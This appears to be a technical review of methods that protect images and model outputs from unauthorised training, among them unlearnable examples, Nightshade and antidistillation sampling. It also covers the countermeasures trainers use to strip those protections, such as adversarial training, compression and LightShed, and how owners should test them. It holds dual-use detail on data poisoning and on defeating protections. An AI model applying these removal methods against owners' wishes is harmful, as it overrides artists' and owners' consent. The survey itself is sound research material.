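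Matching features requires much less computation, since each update differentiates through only the encoder. But it works only if the trainer's generator responds to similar features. Glaze aims to protect one artist's style, while Nightshade aims to make training without permission costly by damaging what the generator produces for a common word, which affects all the generator's users.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed protections for visual content and found that most tests involved trainers who made little or no attempt to defeat the protection, and that little evidence came from outside controlled benchmarks. Removal tools such as LightShed now target both Glaze and Nightshade.

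Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, supplies faulty data in bulk with the stated aim of damaging AI models. It is closer to an attack than a protection, because it doesn't make any owner's work harder for models to learn from.

### Model outputs that teach less

An AI developer may also want to protect its model's replies from distillation, in which someone trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Written-out reasoning is especially useful for this because it gives the student every step to imitate.

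Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, adjust how the teacher chooses each token. They use a surrogate student with parameters $\theta_P$ and a loss $\ell$ on the task they want to protect. For each candidate token, they calculate how fast this loss would change if the surrogate took a tiny training step on it:

$$\Delta(\text{token}) = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)\cdot \nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(\text{token};\theta_P)$$

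This is an outer gradient truncated to one training step. Calculating it directly would require a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. But the same product also measures how fast a token's log-probability rises as the surrogate's parameters move in the direction that increases $\ell$. Two runs of the surrogate therefore estimate it for every token at once:

$$\Delta(\cdot) \approx \frac{\log p(\cdot\,;\theta_P+\epsilon\nabla\ell)-\log p(\cdot\,;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

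The developer calculates $\nabla\ell$ once and saves a slightly worse copy of the surrogate. Tokens that are more probable under the worse copy than under the original would harm a student trained on them.

The teacher then adds $\lambda\Delta$ to each token's log-probability, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and $\Delta$ values of −1, 1 and 2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the probabilities become 35%, 62% and 3%. The teacher now usually picks the second token, which was already plausible, and the third remains rare.

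Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a student from a different model family than the surrogate. They compared it with simply making the teacher's choices more random. Adding enough randomness to push the student below its accuracy before distillation reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher could still reach 70%.

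The method can make replies worse for users in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* that the method could make the teacher switch languages mid-solution or write meaningless fragments, even when the final answer was correct. Running the surrogate for every token also slows the replies.

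Dao and colleagues instead train a small add-on network in advance, so the developer doesn't need the surrogate when the teacher answers users. One gradient keeps the teacher's output close to normal, and another makes it harder to imitate. When the two conflict, the method increases the weight on the second. For example, if the first is (−0.5, 1) and the second is (1, 0), adding 1.5 times the second to the first gives (1, 1), which still pushes towards protection. They report that imitation became much less successful, while the teacher's accuracy and fluency stayed close to normal.

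Other methods from 2026 limit the harm to users by changing less text or changing it for fewer people. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) lets a provider show the original reasoning to authorised users and an edited version to everyone else. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the writing style only when a query looks like an attempt at distillation, and aims to keep the answer correct. This method depends on recognising such queries, but *DistillGuard* (2026) argues that a provider can't tell them from legitimate ones.

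*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested gradient-guided word swaps and full rewriting. Swapping 30 tokens had little effect, possibly because 30 was too few. Rewritten reasoning lowered student models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro to about 10%, close to random guessing.

However, a student model can learn from more than the teacher's text. *DistillGuard* concludes that changing a model's outputs is generally not enough to prevent distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths on a student with half a billion parameters. The defences broke easily when the student also trained by reinforcement learning, in which the signal can come from checking the student's own answers.

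## How a trainer can recover the value of protected data

Almost all the results for protected images so far come from trainers who used the images as they found them. A trainer who suspects a protection can change the training method, process the images before training, or start from a model that already recognises objects. Researchers have published countermeasures of all three kinds, and most well-known image protections fail against at least one.

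### Noticing the protection

A trainer who holds back some of the protected images for validation may not notice a problem at first, because those images contain the same shortcut and the model scores well on them. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2024) describes two tests that reveal the shortcut without any clean images.

One test trains a network with a single hidden layer, which is too simple to learn much from real photographs. The network reached 57% training accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 and over 97% on six protected versions. The other test darkens every training image by half the full brightness range, then checks the model on held-back images at normal brightness. Accuracy was 49% with clean data and at least 97% with protected data, because the shortcut still works after a brightness change that makes the photographs' own features much less useful.

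These tests assess a whole dataset and do not identify individual protected images. When 60% of the images were protected, the brightness test's result was still above 70%, the alarm threshold Zhu and colleagues chose. When 40% were protected, the result fell below that threshold for three of the five protections. A trainer who continues after an alarm is a greater threat to the owner than one who discards the data.

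### Adversarial training

Adversarial training searches, at each step, for the small change to each image that most raises the model's loss, then trains the model on the changed images. Researchers developed it to make models resist adversarial examples. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) showed that it also works against unlearnable examples.

Suppose the owner has added a change $\delta$, within a budget $\epsilon$, to an original image $x$ with label $y$. The trainer searches over further changes $r$ within the same budget. For any model $w$,

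$$\ell(x,\, y;\, w) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert r \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta+r,\, y;\, w)$$

The search covers the change $r = -\delta$, which restores the original image, so the largest loss over the search is at least the loss on the original. By making this largest loss small, the trainer also makes the loss small on the original images, even without having seen them.

In the two-input model from the discussion of shortcuts, $x_1$ was a real feature equal to the label, the owner set $x_2$ to three times the label, and ordinary training gave weights of 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose the trainer's budget is enough to move $x_2$ by 3 but $x_1$, say the outline of an animal, by only 0.2. With the ordinary weights, the worst change shifts the prediction by 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.92. A model with a weight of 1 on the real feature and 0 on the shortcut fits the data equally well, but the worst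 change shifts its prediction by only 0.2, so adversarial training favours the real feature.

Tao and colleagues tested DeepConfuse and five simpler protections on CIFAR-10, limiting both the protective changes and the changes made in adversarial training to 8/255. ResNet-18 reached between 9% and 61% accuracy with ordinary training and between 83% and 87% with adversarial training. Adding random noise of the same size during training helped very little in most cases, so adversarial training's search for the worst change to each image matters.

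Adversarial training lowers accuracy and requires more computation. A model adversarially trained on clean images reached only 85.18% accuracy, compared with 94.62% for ordinary training, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from adversarial training rather than the protection. If the search for a perturbation takes ten steps per image, each training step needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

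A smaller budget for the trainer reduces accuracy less and is often enough. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, kept the owner's budget at 8/255 and varied the trainer's. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Trainer's budget 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66% | 93.74% | 92.37% | 89.51% |
| Adversarial examples | 22.51% | 92.16% | 90.53% | 88.02% |
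| Synthetic squares | 11.63% | 91.71% | 90.42% | 87.26% |
| Error-minimising noise | 13.20% | 22.08% | 71.43% | 88.62% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18% | 14.28% | 25.41% | 48.16% |
| Stable error-minimising noise | 13.00% | 12.16% | 11.49% | 31.92% |

Against adversarial examples and synthetic squares, the trainer recovered almost everything with the smallest budget, ending less than three points below ordinary training on clean images. The last two protections in the table were designed specifically to survive adversarial training.

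### The budget at which adversarial training fails

If the owner can change pixels by much more than the trainer's search covers, some of the shortcut remains after the trainer's worst change. Zhu and colleagues proved that an owner with four times the trainer's budget can choose noise that keeps the classes linearly separable after any change the trainer might make. They also proved that if a budget of $\epsilon$ is enough to make the data linearly separable under ordinary training, then $\epsilon + \eta$ is enough against adversarial training with budget $\eta$.

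The proof of the factor of four applies only when images have many pixels or the trainer's budget is large. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images of 3,072 values each in ten classes, the budget must be at least about 48/255, so the evidence for realistic budgets on such small images is experimental. Zhu and colleagues trained on images with error-minimising noise of 8/255 and got 10% accuracy with a trainer's budget of 2/255, 70% with 4/255 and 77% with 6/255. Accuracy fell again at larger budgets, to 62% at 16/255.

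The 10% at 2/255 is hard to reconcile with the 71% that Liu, Xu and colleagues report for the same kind of noise and the same budgets. The results probably differ because Zhu and colleagues switched off the random cropping and flipping that trainers normally use. The theorem shows only that suitable noise exists. In the table above, adversarial examples failed even with eight times the trainer's budget.

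An owner could raise the noise limit to 16/255 so that the protection survives adversarial training at 8/255, but the changes would be easier to see. Designers have mostly looked for better noise within 8/255 instead. Robust error-minimising noise, published in 2022, trains the owner's surrogate adversarially and crafts the noise to work under the worst-case change. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that the adversarially trained surrogate helped, but crafting for the worst case did not. They crafted the noise against random changes instead, which improved the protection and cut the crafting time on CIFAR-10 from 22 hours to 6.

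Their noise depends on guessing what the trainer will do. When they crafted it for a trainer's budget of 1/255 and the trainer used 4/255 instead, accuracy rose from 32% to 68%. The noise also transferred badly to DenseNet-121, a network with a different pattern of connections, which reached 78% accuracy, compared with 83% on clean images.

The inequality limits the loss on original images only if the trainer can make the worst-case loss small. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, made this difficult with noise that mixes up the classes' features. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, one version pushes each image away from the centre of its own class in a surrogate's feature space, and another pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class. With equal budgets of 8/255, accuracy under adversarial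 training fell by 13.31 points, about as much as if 83% of the training data had been discarded.

That protection does little against ordinary training. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, ordinary training on the protected images reached 83.10% accuracy, compared with 73.61% for adversarial training. Wen and colleagues suggest combining two kinds of noise to protect against both kinds of training, but both kinds of noise must then share one perturbation budget.

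### Compression and greyscale

A trainer can compress protected images with almost no computation. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested JPEG compression, greyscale conversion and a reduced number of brightness levels against 12 protections, and restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.73% on average.

Converting a photograph to greyscale removes shortcuts made of colour but keeps the shapes. A common formula for grey is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. If the owner raises red by 6 and lowers green by 3, the grey value changes by only 0.03, so the shortcut disappears.

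JPEG splits an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Suppose a pattern has strength 82 and the owner's noise raises it to 92. If JPEG rounds to multiples of 5, the results are 80 and 90, so the noise survives. At a lower quality setting, it might round to multiples of 40, and both become 80. Coarse rounding can also enlarge a change, since 95 and 105 would become 80 and 120. It still works against the protection because it breaks the noise's consistent pattern.

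*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) measured the effect of JPEG compression on pictures protected against use in teaching an image generator a new object or style. Before compression, most pixel changes were close to the largest increase or decrease allowed. Afterward, they formed a bell curve centred at or near zero. Compression also made the generator's internal encodings of the pictures more like those of clean pictures.

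The best method depends on how the owner made the noise. Surrogates with little training tend to produce smooth, coloured noise, which converting the images to greyscale removes, while fully trained surrogates produce fine-grained noise, which JPEG compression removes. A trainer who doesn't know how the data was protected can try each method and compare the results on a small set of clean labelled images.

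Owners can prepare for a particular kind of compression, and the noise that Liu, Chen and Zhang made with a linear classifier survives greyscale conversion. Blurring also failed against the stable error-minimising noise of Liu, Xu and colleagues, who doubled the owner's noise budget to 16/255 and combined three blurring filters with light adversarial training. Training on data protected with adversarial examples then gave 82% to 85% accuracy, but training on data protected with their own noise gave only 22% to 24%. Another design, described in the survey by Li and colleagues, hides the features of whole images in the photographs because these are harder to remove than fine texture. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* tested noise designed to withstand compression and found it stronger, but still not a dependable protection.

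### Projecting out the shortcut

Yu and colleagues found that most protective noise is linearly separable, so a trainer can find it with a linear classifier. In their 2023 work on unlearnable datasets, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fit such a classifier to the protected images. Its weights for each class form a direction in pixel space that points largely along the shortcut. The trainer then removes each image's component along these directions and trains a deep network on what is left.

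Suppose each image has two pixels and the classifier finds the direction (0.6, 0.8). An original image (10, 5) has a component of 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 along that direction, and removing it leaves (4, −3). If the owner adds noise of (3, 4), which lies along the same direction, the protected image is (13, 9). Its component is 15, and removing that also leaves (4, −3). This step removes all of the noise, along with whatever the original image had in that direction.

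The method removes little of the photograph in practice, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and so at most ten of 3,072 directions are removed. It needs only one linear classifier and one subtraction per image. It is suited to noise that all images of a class share. An owner can counter it by giving each image a different pattern, which ten directions may not capture, or by using autoregressive noise, which a linear classifier can hardly detect.

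### Strong augmentation

Trainers normally crop and flip images at random, which is a mild form of data augmentation. Stronger transformations can break a shortcut. UEraser, published in 2023, distorts colours and textures, shuffles colour channels and applies other random changes. Early in training, it makes several versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, where the shortcut works worst.

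In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (October 2026) tried to learn the transformations instead of choosing them by hand. They first train a surrogate on the protected images until it relies on the shortcut. They then search a set of up to 18 operations for the combination that most raises the surrogate's loss, with a penalty for changing the image's content too much. Because the search uses gradients, it applies all the operations at once with adjustable weights, and later sharpens the weights until they select particular operations. Ordinary automatic augmentation tools may preserve the shortcut, because some look for transformations that lower the training loss, and a working shortcut lowers it.

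When trained on data protected with error-minimising noise, ResNet-18 reached 80.0% accuracy with the learned transformations, 77.29% with random choices from the same operations, and 83.88% with UEraser. Dang and colleagues then reused the learned transformations on autoregressive noise, where accuracy was 22.10%, compared with 48.01% for random choices and 89.36% for UEraser, because the search had fitted the transformations to one shortcut. A new search on noise from the neural tangent kernel raised accuracy on that noise from 54.95% to 85.88%, but UEraser reached 90.21%.

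UEraser, the older method, did better than the learned transformations on all six protections in the comparison, and it did so without information about which protection had been applied. However, its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 91.93% compared with 95.57%, and Dang and colleagues note that it extends the training of ResNet-18 from 30 passes through the data to 200.

Zhu and colleagues combined strong augmentation with noise designed to be hard for a small network. They also compared the main countermeasures on CIFAR-10.

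| Protection | No countermeasure | Adversarial training | Compression | UEraser | Augmentation plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in square regions | 19.86% | 85.78% | 67.11% | 82.66% | 93.51% |
| Error-minimising | 10.09% | 84.00% | 85.24% | 86.37% | 88.01% |
| Error-maximising | 7.19% | 84.75% | 84.36% | 47.46% | 61.19% |
| Robust error-minimising | 25.30% | 81.06% | 83.84% | 78.39% | 79.28% |
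| Neural tangent kernel | 11.23% | 84.19% | 85.64% | 82.15% | 89.00% |
| Autoregressive | 17.18% | 85.25% | 85.11% | 87.21% | 80.20% |
| Mixed-up features | 83.10% | 73.61% | 77.02% | 87.40% | 88.17% |

No countermeasure is best against every protection, but at least one gives about 84% or more against each. An owner who tests a protection against only one countermeasure could easily miss the most effective one.

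A trainer who reaches 84% accuracy with 50,000 protected images has gained roughly what 5,000 unprotected ones would have provided. Fowl and colleagues got 82.30% from a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, although the settings differ. The results above 90%, with light adversarial training or strong augmentation, are a more serious loss for the owner.

### Tools that learn to remove a protection

Anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade, the tools for protecting artwork, so a trainer can run them on unprotected pictures to produce as many pairs of clean and protected images as they like. LightShed, a 2025 method, learns from such pairs to estimate the changes that protection has made to a new picture. It uses the estimate to decide whether the picture is protected, and if so subtracts the estimated changes. Its developers reported that it detected pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy.

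*BridgePure* (2025) exploits the same weakness in protections that run as an online service. The trainer submits a small set of similar images, receives the protected versions, and trains a generative model to turn protected images back into clean ones. The trainer doesn't need the protection's code or the originals of the images they want to clean.

An owner with a private tool can limit a trainer's access to pairs of original and protected pictures by never releasing both versions. This doesn't work for a public tool, because trainers can run it on their own pictures to make pairs. The tool's designers can vary the noise from picture to picture, but a trainer can sample that variation by running the tool on many pictures.

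A trainer can also repair the network without changing the images. Li and colleagues describe a finding that slightly changing the parameters of a network already trained on protected data can restore much of its performance.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Most experiments on unlearnable examples start with random parameters, but in practice many trainers start with a model already trained on another dataset. In March 2026, *When Priors Backfire* showed that starting with a pretrained model alone weakens most protections. The table compares ResNet-18 networks trained on protected CIFAR-10 from random parameters and from parameters trained on ImageNet. The pretrained network reached 84.10% on clean images.

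| Protection | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Synthetic squares | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Game-theoretic noise | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

A pretrained network has already learned much of what it needs to recognise animals and vehicles, so the shortcut has less of an advantage. When the researchers gradually replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, accuracy on protected images fell steadily. A larger pretrained network, ResNet-50, reached 71.42% even on the game-theoretic noise, which otherwise looks like an exception.

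The trainer gets this advantage without suspecting that the data is protected, and may have chosen a pretrained model only to save time. The experiment probably understates what a good trainer could achieve, because its fine-tuned model reached only 84.10% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, while ResNet-18 reaches 92% to 95% from a random start in other papers. Some pretrained vision transformers, a newer type of network, stayed above 90% on data protected by one of the methods.

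BAIT, the protection that the paper proposes, returns to the two-level problem. Its owner uses a pretrained surrogate and one noise pattern $\delta^j$ for each class $j$, and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell(x^i + \delta^j,\, y^j;\, \hat{w}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w}\; \ell(x^i + \delta^i,\, y^i;\, w)$$

Here $x^i$ is an image of class $i$, $y^i$ is its label, and $j$ is a different class. The right-hand side is ordinary training on protected images. The left-hand side requires noise strong enough to override the content of the photograph, so that a photograph of a dog with the noise made for cats is classified as a cat. Error-minimising noise only has to help the model find the correct label, and a pretrained model may find that label without help. Giving the older methods a pretrained surrogate did little to close the gap, and error-minimising noise still left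 accuracy at 59.84%.

BAIT approximates the solution by differentiating through one training step, as DeepConfuse did in 2019. It also makes the task harder in stages. The wrong class is first the one that the surrogate most easily confuses with the correct class, then a random class, and finally the least likely class. Accuracy was 23.68% with only the first stage and 14.40% with all three.

JPEG compression can still undo much of BAIT's protection. Accuracy on BAIT's images was 27.48% at quality 20 but 68.08% at quality 10, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed in the same way. *When Priors Backfire* dismisses this case because such strong compression visibly damages the images, but a trainer only needs the model to work, and 68% is far better than 14%. Like other methods that use the same noise for a whole class, BAIT also lets a trainer who finds a single original remove the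 noise from the rest of the class.

### Mixing in clean images

A trainer with other data can also dilute the protection. In the two-input example, adding the clean images $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, with labels 1 and −1, defeats the shortcut. Fitting the clean images requires $w_1 = 1$, and fitting the protected ones then requires $w_2 = 0$. The model learns the real feature, as it would from the clean images alone.

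This defeats an owner who wants to damage the model, because the trainer's accuracy no longer falls. An owner who only wants to stop the trainer from benefiting from the protected images fails only to the extent that adding them gives higher accuracy than training on the clean data alone. In the example, adding them gives no improvement, but with a pretrained network the gain varies greatly. The table uses results from *When Priors Backfire*.

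| Training data | Half protected | 90% protected |
|---|---|---|
| Clean part alone | 80.02% | 67.57% |
| With BAIT's images added | 81.11% | 71.88% |
| With error-minimising images added | 83.04% | 77.28% |
| With transferable unlearnable examples added | 83.54% | 82.97% |
| With the same images added unprotected | 84.10% | 84.10% |

In both columns, BAIT's images gave the trainer about a quarter of the gain that unprotected images would have given. When 90% of the data were protected, error-minimising images gave 59% of that gain and transferable unlearnable examples gave 93%. Whether the usual claim that diluted data add nothing is true therefore depends on the protection and on where the trainer starts.

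### Who moves last

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong, Carlini and Tramèr argued that owners face a more basic problem than any single countermeasure, because they must choose a protection before publishing, while a trainer can keep the pictures and wait until someone finds a way around it. The owner can improve the protection on later pictures but can't change those already collected, so the two sides don't take turns as they would in an arms race.

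Fawkes and LowKey alter portraits so that face recognition systems learn the wrong features. In tests, newer recognition models resisted alterations that had fooled older ones, although nobody had designed them to do so. A trainer with access to the tools could also use them to make altered portraits and train a model to recognize faces despite the changes.

The argument holds only if the published copies cannot be recalled, which is nearly always the case once someone has scraped them. Replacing a picture on a website with a better-protected version may even help the trainer, who can compare the two versions or average them to weaken the noise.

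The record so far supports the assumption that better methods for recovering protected data will arrive. DeepConfuse appeared in 2019, and adversarial training defeated it in 2021. By 2023, simple compression had defeated many protections from 2021 and 2022, including some designed to withstand adversarial training. Nightshade appeared in 2024, and LightShed, a method for removing its perturbations, followed in 2025. Trainers have also benefited from progress unrelated to protections, most clearly from pretraining. The protections from 2026 are too new to show whether they will last. Certified guarantees try to cover a range of trainers in advance, but they hold only for the range they state.

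The weakest premise is that the data keeps its value while the trainer waits. Product photographs or market data may be worth little after a year, although a face or an artist's style is still worth learning in five. An owner who needs protection for a year only needs it to withstand the methods available during that year.

The best reply to Radiya-Dixit and colleagues is that a protection can be worthwhile if it makes the data harder to use than the alternatives. A trainer must discover that the data are protected, try several countermeasures, obtain clean images to compare them, and accept extra computation or lower accuracy. If 1% of a huge collection is protected, compressing every image would degrade the other 99%, and the trainer may do better to drop the protected images or buy a licence. This reply is weaker when a countermeasure takes almost no extra effort, such as using a pretrained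 model that the trainer would have used anyway. It fails when the trainer can't substitute other data. For example, a company that wants to recognise one particular person needs photographs of that person, so it has a strong reason to wait for a countermeasure that works.

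## Testing a protection before releasing the data

Since an owner can't improve a protection after releasing the data, any testing has to come first. Most trainers will also have other data, so the owner needs to know how much the protected data would add to it, and how much the originals would have added.

### The three-run comparison

The owner, or an auditor, trains the same kind of model on three collections:

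1. Other clean data alone, similar to what a trainer could get elsewhere.
2. The same clean data plus the protected set.
3. The same clean data plus the original, unprotected set.

All three models then take the same test, on clean examples that played no part in crafting the protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that they score 80%, 81% and 88%. The originals would have been worth 8 points to the trainer and the protected versions are worth 1, so the protection denies 7 of the 8 points. In general,

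$$\text{share denied} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{protected}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{other}}}$$

where each $A$ is the accuracy of one of the three models. Here it is 7/8, or 87.5%.

Published tests often omit a model trained on the clean data plus the unprotected originals. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) follows a common protocol that compares a model trained on clean and protected data with one trained on the clean data alone, and treats a small gap as success. But a gap of 1 point is a good result if the originals would have added 8 points, and a bad one if they would have added 1.5.

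*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives real figures for all the runs, with half of CIFAR-10 protected. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half raised accuracy to 95.12% when it was unprotected and to 92.51% when it was protected with error-minimising noise. Zhang, Sun and colleagues cite the 92.51% as a failure of older protections, but by the formula, the noise still denied about two-thirds of the value of the added half.

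With their own protection, accuracy fell to 69.68%, far below that of the first run. The formula would give 642% as the share denied, but an owner who only wants to deny the data should count anything above 100% as 100%, because the trainer can discard the protected half.

Chance also affects the result, because models trained on the same data with different random seeds usually get different scores. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With one run of each kind, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the 1-point gain in the example could easily be luck. With ten runs of each kind, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the trainer has so much other data that even the originals add only half a point, the share denied will be mostly noise, and the owner should report the accuracies instead.

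### What to vary

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) that poisoning results were highly sensitive to the test setup. One set of three runs therefore tests the protection against only one trainer, and the owner has to repeat the runs for others.

The easiest mistake is to test a protection only on the architecture used to craft it. In *When Priors Backfire*, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 39.68% accuracy after training on photographs of house numbers protected with game-theoretic noise. A pretrained ResNet-50 reached 91.74% on the same kind of data, almost the 92.09% it reached with clean photographs. An owner who tested only ResNet-18 would have released data with almost no protection against ResNet-50.

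**Starting weights.** A test that always starts from random weights misses trainers who use pretrained models. On CIFAR-100, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 55.53% accuracy with error-minimising noise and 55.73% with clean images. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) therefore treats training from scratch as only one of several training methods that a protection should withstand. An owner should test with the pretrained models that are popular for their kind of data.

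**Training length.** A model may be more accurate halfway through training than at the end, and a trainer with a few clean validation images can keep the best version. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) plots training and test accuracy after every pass through the data, for ordinary training and for adversarial training with four budgets. An owner can plot the same curves, and should record the accuracy of the version a trainer would keep.

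**Share of protected data.** Small amounts of clean data can change a test's result. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024), accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.6% when a strengthened form of error-minimising noise covered 95% of the images, and 87.6% when it covered 80%. These figures don't include a run on the clean images alone, so we can't tell from them how much the protected images contributed to accuracy.

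Average accuracy can also hide the result an owner cares about. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples* includes a test in which only the bird images in CIFAR-10 are protected. If accuracy on birds fell from 90% to 10% and the other nine classes stayed the same, average accuracy would fall by only 8 points. An owner who supplies one class should measure accuracy on that class separately.

### Give the trainer a fair chance

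Poor training can make a protection look better than it is. Suppose well-trained models would score 80% without the data, 86% with the protected data and 88% with the unprotected data. The protection then denies only 2 of the 8 points that the data could add. An auditor who stops training too early might get 72%, 73% and 77%, and conclude that the protection denies 4 of 5 points. The second model scores so low partly because it stopped training before it learned all it could from the protected data. To catch this, the auditor can check whether the third model does about as well as published models trained on similar data.

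The more serious omission is a trainer who adapts. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) describes trainers with three levels of knowledge, which make a reasonable test plan:

- A trainer who suspects nothing may still use strong augmentation or adversarial training out of habit.
- A trainer who suspects a protection, but doesn't know which, tries general countermeasures and adds some clean data.
- A trainer who knows the method designs a countermeasure for it.

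For the last of these, the auditor should give the crafting code to someone whose job is to defeat the protection. If the public could obtain pairs of original and protected images, that person should have such pairs too.

The owner should apply countermeasures in the second run and use the best result that the trainer could find with a clean validation set. If compressing the protected images raises the invented 81% to 85%, the protection denies the trainer 3 of the 8 points instead of 7. The first and third runs should keep whatever training works best for clean data. Using adversarial training in all three runs would lower the value of the originals and so hide part of the trainer's gain.

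### How countermeasures change the ranking

*APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source benchmark with nine protections for labelled images, eight countermeasures and four common kinds of augmentation. An owner can use its code to run many of these tests. The table, from the 2023 preprint, gives ResNet-18's accuracy when trained on fully protected CIFAR-10. The last column shows the highest accuracy with any countermeasure or augmentation. Training on clean images gave 94.32% accuracy.

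| Protection | None | Greyscale | JPEG | UEraser | AVATAR | Adversarial training | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 6.27% | 11.01% | 84.08% | 79.05% | 87.75% | 79.92% | 87.75% |
| Autoregressive noise | 11.74% | 35.17% | 84.75% | 90.12% | 88.60% | 81.15% | 90.12% |
| Synthetic squares | 13.06% | 64.70% | 80.14% | 92.83% | 76.90% | 81.38% | 92.83% |
| One changed pixel | 14.69% | 19.88% | 78.48% | 77.99% | 66.16% | 14.95% | 78.48% |
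| DeepConfuse | 15.19% | 85.55% | 83.57% | 92.17% | 82.10% | 76.85% | 92.17% |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.47% | 92.27% | 85.44% | 92.43% | 82.42% | 77.46% | 92.43% |
| Error-minimising | 20.78% | 92.03% | 80.72% | 93.61% | 75.62% | 82.51% | 93.61% |
| Neural tangent kernel | 22.76% | 70.41% | 68.72% | 86.78% | 86.22% | 69.70% | 86.78% |
| Error-minimising, pretrained surrogate | 70.38% | 63.35% | 85.21% | 88.44% | 85.94% | 81.49% | 88.44% |

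AVATAR is a countermeasure that adds random noise to each image and then restores the image with a pretrained diffusion model.

Without countermeasures, adversarial examples are the strongest protection and the neural tangent kernel is the second weakest. After JPEG compression, the neural tangent kernel ranks first and adversarial examples rank sixth. The order changes again in the last column. Error-minimising noise from a pretrained surrogate looks useless at 70.38% without countermeasures, but when each protection faces the countermeasure that works best against it, this noise does better than five methods that started between 11% and 21%.

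Changing one pixel gives the best result in the last column, and adversarial training hardly affects it. However, the method can change that pixel by any amount, so its budget isn't comparable with a limit of 8/255. It is also vulnerable to CutMix, an ordinary augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another. CutMix raised accuracy to 64.72%.

An owner should correct for the benchmark's limits. Its tests with 20% to 80% of the data protected don't include a model trained on the clean part alone. Training length may also differ between the methods compared. Qin and colleagues give 200 passes through the data as the general setting for CIFAR-10, but an appendix lists 50 for ordinary training, 200 for JPEG and 300 for UEraser. If the appendix is right, longer training may explain part of the recovery seen with JPEG and UEraser.

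Results on small images may not carry over to larger ones either. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, UEraser raised the accuracy of models trained on images with error-minimising noise from 2.94% to only 44.07%, compared with 72.44% for training on clean images. The benchmark covers only images, so owners of text or audio have to build their own version.

### A bound on models near a surrogate

Tests can only cover the trainers that someone thought to try. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, tried to prove a ceiling on accuracy instead. Their certificate works as follows:

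1. Train a surrogate model on the protected data, and call its parameters $\hat{\theta}$.
2. Make 1,000 copies, and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter of each copy.
3. Measure each copy's accuracy on clean test data, and sort the results.
4. Read off the accuracy at a high percentile, with a small allowance for having only 1,000 copies.

The certificate covers models whose parameters are random draws of this kind, even if the centre of the draws moves away from $\hat{\theta}$ by a distance of up to $\eta$. With probability at least $q$, such a model does no better than the accuracy at percentile

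$$\bar{q} = F\!\left(F^{-1}(q) + \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $F(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. In the main experiments $q$ is 0.9. With $\sigma = 0.8$ and $\eta = 1$, the formula gives $F(1.28 + 1.25)$, or 0.994, so the bound is at or near the highest accuracy among the 1,000 copies.

Wang and colleagues also lower this bound by crafting error-minimising noise with one pattern per class, randomly disturbing the surrogate's parameters as they do so. At $\eta = 1$, the published bound is 13.72% for CIFAR-10 and 1.61% for 100 classes of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure includes an adjustment of −0.68 points to make methods easier to compare, so the bound an owner could quote is 14.40%. This bound applies to the test set used. Extending it to new images from the same source adds about 5 points if the owner tests on 5,000 images.

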